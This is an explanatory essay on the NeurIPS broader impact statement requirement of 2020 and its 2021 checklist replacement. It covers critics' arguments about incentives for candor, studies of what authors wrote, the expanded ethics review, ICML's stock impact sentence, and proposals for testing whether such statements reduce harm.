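### How many researchers agreed with Domingos?

Iason Gabriel, who led the 2020 ethics review, had heard the theory that a silent majority in AI was "very hostile to ethics". He said he had mostly encountered "almost a sense of relief" that researchers could finally talk about these problems and no longer had to treat them as a personal moral crisis. He probably did hear this often, but researchers who thought the process was political had little reason to tell the person running it.

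Matthew Hutson, who covered the new rules for the New Yorker in *Who Should Stop Unethical AI?* (2021), thought more people would probably have protested if they had not feared a backlash. He noticed that some of the praise for a professor emeritus who had spoken out came from anonymous accounts. This fits his suggestion, but the accounts could equally belong to just a few people, or to people outside the field.

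Domingos found plenty of support in a Twitter poll that he admitted was unscientific. The survey by Abuhamad and Rheault is also of little help, because a respondent could dislike the "broader impact" framing without seeing political bias in the reviews. Hutson found no representative poll, so claims about a silent majority or a relieved majority remain guesses.

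## Was the requirement too weak?

Domingos thought NeurIPS had gone too far. Other critics shared the organizers' worries about harm but thought the rule achieved too little, because an author could satisfy it with a few vague sentences and gained nothing by being frank.

### What candor could cost an author

Jessica Hullman had pointed out that an author who knew of a danger reviewers might miss was slightly safer keeping quiet about it. As a rough illustration, suppose a paper is technically good enough to be accepted but could help with covert surveillance. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that it has a 5% chance of reaching ethics review if the author doesn't mention this use and a 20% chance if the author describes it. In 2020 the program chairs rejected four of the 13 papers that reached ethics review, or 31%. At that rate, the quiet author's risk of rejection is 0.05 × 0.31, or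 about 1.5%, and the candid author's is 0.20 × 0.31, or about 6.2%.

This assumes that ethics reviewers treat the two authors alike. They might be more lenient with someone who raised the problem first and suggested a safeguard. But candor makes ethics review four times as likely in this example, so it would be the safer choice only if the candid author's chance of rejection at that stage were less than a quarter of the other author's.

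Hullman wrote that keeping quiet about risks "shouldn't make the outcome of my paper any worse", which is a bit too strong. Some of the seven conditionally accepted papers needed a clearer account of their risks, so an author who left out a risk might have to write about it anyway.

Most authors risked much less. Only 13 of about 1,900 technically strong papers (0.7%) reached ethics review. If candor had quadrupled the chance of review, an average author's risk of rejection on ethical grounds would have risen from 0.2% to 0.8%. Most respondents to the author survey also believed that the statements played no part in decisions, so fear of rejection probably explains only a few of the vague statements.

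Hullman also couldn't work out what the statements were for. At the conference's workshops, the main aim seemed to be to give researchers practice in thinking about ethics, but some speakers seemed to want disclosure so that other people could judge which technologies to pursue. Such disclosure may mean supplying evidence against one's own work, which an author can avoid by reflecting in private. Advocates often called the requirement a big experiment. Hullman found this honest but thought it a poor way to win the trust of researchers who wanted to know what it would lead to.

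### Purpose, timing and employers

Prunkl and colleagues also complained that NeurIPS had not explained whether it wanted to raise awareness, find unethical research, or get researchers to take responsibility. Without a stated aim, nobody could check whether the rule was working.

Critics also objected to the late timing, but asking earlier has a problem too. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) takes it from the technology scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can see what needs changing, and by the time that is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. When a paper is submitted to a conference, the project is in its late stages but the technology is often still new, so the timing was less of a problem for readers than for authors.

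Prunkl and colleagues also worried about the influence of employers. A company has commercial and legal reasons to play down the risks of its research, and its staff may write about minor dangers that don't threaten the business. Opt-out rates, the simplest available measure, don't show industry authors avoiding the task. Ashurst and colleagues found that 7% of papers with only industry affiliations opted out of discussing impacts, compared with 11% of purely academic papers. But the industry figure represents just eight opt-outs, and even a long statement can leave out the risks that threaten the business.

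Prunkl and colleagues recommended that conferences explain the purpose of the statements and publish examples. They suggested giving authors access to ethics experts, awarding prizes for good statements, and looking for ways to reduce the legal and reputational harm that authors could face for admitting risks. They also encouraged conferences to make the statements part of peer review, possibly with rejection for unsatisfactory ones.

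That last proposal would give authors a reason to try harder, but it could worsen Hullman's problem if reviewers penalized authors for the risks they disclosed instead of judging how well they described those risks. Prizes avoid this, though only a few authors would have a realistic chance of winning one.

### Early help and early doubts

Some of the guidance that authors wanted already existed. *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, by Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues, gave unofficial advice on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Five of its seven authors, including Leike and Dafoe, also wrote the critique with Prunkl. They hoped that assessing impacts would, over time, build the field's expertise in governing technology and its links with policymakers. On this view, weak statements in the first year would matter less if later ones improved.

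Prunkl and colleagues acknowledged that more detailed guidance can encourage boilerplate, stock text that satisfies a rule but contains nothing about the particular paper. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors in 2020 closely followed the few bullet points in the official template.

The five commenters on Ofer's LessWrong post also disagreed about whether a weak rule was worth having. Gordon Seidoh Worley called it a "small win" even without much guidance. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel expected Goodhart's law to apply, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. In this case, authors would learn to write paragraphs that only looked reflective. A third commenter dismissed the rule as "wokeness gone wild", and Wei Dai asked whether wokeness would lead to a better morality or do a lot of damage before collapsing.

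A longer discussion took place at a full-day NeurIPS workshop on December 12, 2020. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that co-hosted the workshop, gave most of the day to panels because it was often hard to disagree productively about the statements on social media. Brent Hecht and Iason Gabriel sat on the peer review panel with the philosopher of science Heather Douglas. Boyarskaya and colleagues presented their study at the workshop, and the 2021 program chairs drew on the discussions when they changed the rule.

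### What authors wrote

Boyarskaya and colleagues read the statements in 35 accepted papers that were already online as preprints, looking for what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called failures of imagination, visions of the future that miss how complicated it will be. Many authors treated a technical advance as a social benefit in itself, or counted only wars and mass disasters as harm. Others left the responsibility to whoever might misuse the method. One team wrote that a failure of its method would confuse researchers or engineers but not "bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences".

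Some statements were better. Some authors admitted how little they could foresee, and one team considered people who label data on crowdsourcing sites. Another team did well to discuss effects on researchers, engineers and society, but did badly in saying that whether the work did harm depended on its users' motives. Boyarskaya and colleagues did not report how common each pattern was, and some authors may have improved their statements before publication.

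For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a larger sample, 300 statements, and grouped the contents into themes. Ashurst and colleagues quote figures from this study showing that 24% of the statements discussed bias, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labor. The labor figure is low given that Hecht and colleagues had thought effects on employment easy to foresee, although many of these papers had no obvious connection to jobs. Nanayakkara and colleagues also found authors who left out negative impacts, mentioned them only briefly, or stated that there were none.

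Ashurst and colleagues covered every accepted paper, so they needed a cruder method and measured the balance between good and bad by counting synonyms. The average statement had 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". For "strength" and "limitation", the averages were 1.3 and 0.6. The true tilt toward benefits may be larger, because an author who says a method could be used in hospitals is probably describing a benefit but may not use any of the counted words.

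Authors also interpreted the task in different ways. Some discussed only effects on their technical field, and others considered only the next six months or only entirely new harms. Statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, compared with 265 in health papers and 223 in language processing papers (excluding the very long GPT-3 statement). The short computer vision statements are a little surprising, since Redmon had left that field over its surveillance and military uses.

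Gabriel was more positive, saying the statements he had read were much better than one would expect from a purely technical audience. This doesn't really contradict the studies, because he compared the statements with what he expected from people with no training in ethics, while Boyarskaya and colleagues compared them with a careful analysis of everyone the work might affect. Someone who wanted the field to start somewhere could be pleased with the statements, but a policymaker hoping to learn about risks would have found most of them of little use.

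### The 2021 checklist

The next program chairs replaced the separate section with a paper checklist that also covered reproducibility, data and limitations. Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted authors to think about these topics together and earlier, so they built the checklist into the paper template. One question was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts, and they could answer "no" without risking rejection for it. In separate ethics guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) asked authors to comment on matters such as whether their data contained personal information or could encode bias.

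The chairs also promised to tell reviewers that authors should be "rewarded, rather than punished" for being open about negative impacts, which directly addressed Hullman's problem. But the discussion now counted toward the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impacts, but authors who did so gave up room they could have used for another experiment.

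Far fewer papers discussed impacts after that. Liu and colleagues searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% had at least attempted one. To see whether the search had missed any, they read a dozen of the other 1,566 papers and found none. But even if about a fifth of those 1,566 papers had discussed impacts, a sample that small would include none of them around one time in 15. In that case, still fewer than half of the accepted papers would have discussed impacts.

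Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements that authors had written voluntarily and found much the same habits as in 2020, when statements were required. Authors discussed positive impacts in 36% of them, although NeurIPS had asked only about negative ones. They often blamed future harm on malicious users or biased data, or left it to practitioners to be careful. One team working on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, wrote that such methods in general had fairness and privacy problems but that its own research should add no new ones.

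Only 26 of the 231 statements proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five the authors had already put one into practice. For example, a team worried about the energy used to train large models had developed an approximation that needed less computation. Liu and colleagues feared that describing harms as beyond one's control might even strengthen the belief that researchers aren't responsible for them.

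### A larger ethics review

NeurIPS relaxed the rule for authors but expanded the ethics review from 22 reviewers to 105. Technical reviewers flagged 265 papers, and the organizers now sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers even when the papers were unlikely to be accepted. Bengio and colleagues, who ran the process, called it "educational, not prohibitive". They accepted eight papers on condition that the authors fixed ethical problems, and all eight eventually appeared.

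The reviews led to some concrete changes. Liu and colleagues describe a team that had used Tiny Images, an image dataset its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The team explained that an earlier paper had used it, and agreed to switch to another. They could easily have left this issue out of a broader impact statement, because they apparently hadn't thought of the dataset as a problem.

But the system still depended on technical reviewers noticing problems. Late in the process, the chairs ran keyword searches and found unflagged papers that used withdrawn datasets or generated faces and voices. They had also initially left out a new track for datasets, where ethical problems are common. The ethics reviewers' expertise also didn't match the flags well. Of the 105 reviewers, 92 knew about discrimination and fairness, which was flagged in 34 papers, but only 13 knew about legal compliance,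 which was flagged in 28.

The figures from 2021 also help test Hullman's argument. About 42 flagged papers were accepted, and the chairs rejected one from the main track on ethical grounds. So roughly one in 43 of the flagged papers that were otherwise good enough was rejected on ethical grounds, compared with four in 13 the year before. If candor again raised the chance of ethics review from 5% to 20%, both invented figures, it would have added about a third of a percentage point to an author's risk of rejection, down from 4.6 points in 2020.

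Authors couldn't know this in advance, but the chairs had promised to reward openness, and most authors still wrote nothing. This suggests that fear of rejection discouraged them less than the lack of any reason to bother. The comparison is imperfect because NeurIPS made the discussion optional and started counting it toward the page limit at the same time.

### ICML's ready-made sentence

By 2023 NeurIPS had softened its checklist question further, so that authors had to say whether they had discussed negative impacts "if appropriate for the scope and focus" of the paper. Hullman reported in a 2024 post that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference, had moved the other way and introduced a required impact statement. It went in a separate section outside the page limit, much like the statement NeurIPS required in 2020.

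ICML gave authors who had little to add a stock statement they could use, which said that their work had many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hullman found this slightly amusing because it sounded like what authors would be thinking anyway.

ICML's stock sentence, which says that no consequence needs highlighting, saves theorists from inventing one and makes it easy to count how many authors have nothing to say. ICML also warned authors that the statement would be visible if someone later flagged the paper for ethics review. Pasting the sentence into a paper on face recognition could therefore look bad, because it puts on record that the author found no consequence worth mentioning. Saying nothing now carries a small risk that it didn't in 2020, but only for papers that a reviewer flags.

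### Citing critics instead

Hullman proposed that authors cite existing critical work, which would move the discussion of impacts into the related-work section, where they already compare their paper with earlier research. Authors would add their own thoughts only where specialists had missed something. They already know that reviewers may object to a missing citation. Many also write this section early, when they might still change the project, although Hullman doubted this would make much difference.

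A commenter predicted that requiring citations to critical work would make things worse, because people would compete to be cited, whereas vacuous statements only waste time. Researchers would rush to publish the standard critical paper on each popular method, and authors facing a deadline would copy the same reference from one another, even if it was bad or outdated. For a very new method, there might be no critical work to cite. Hullman replied that researchers with low-risk papers could presumably still opt out, but accepted that the rule could create an industry of its own.

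The same commenter asked for evidence that any impact statement had ever done more than pad a paper, and proposed a randomized test. NeurIPS could exempt half of its papers from the requirement and check a year later whether those papers had worse effects than the rest.

It would be hard to test whether writing a statement reduces harm. Suppose that 1% of papers without a statement cause some visible harm within a year, and that writing one halves this to 0.5%. Both figures are invented, and the halving is very optimistic. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 papers in each group. The total, about 9,400, is roughly five times the number of papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020.

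A statement written after the research is finished also can't do much to change the paper's effects. If it changes anything, it is probably the author's next project. A better test would assign the requirement to authors instead of papers and track what they did afterwards, such as whether they documented their data, added safeguards or changed topics. Hullman's own proposal would be easier to test, because researchers could ask some authors for a separate statement and others for a discussion within related work, then have specialists grade both without knowing which instructions the authors had received.
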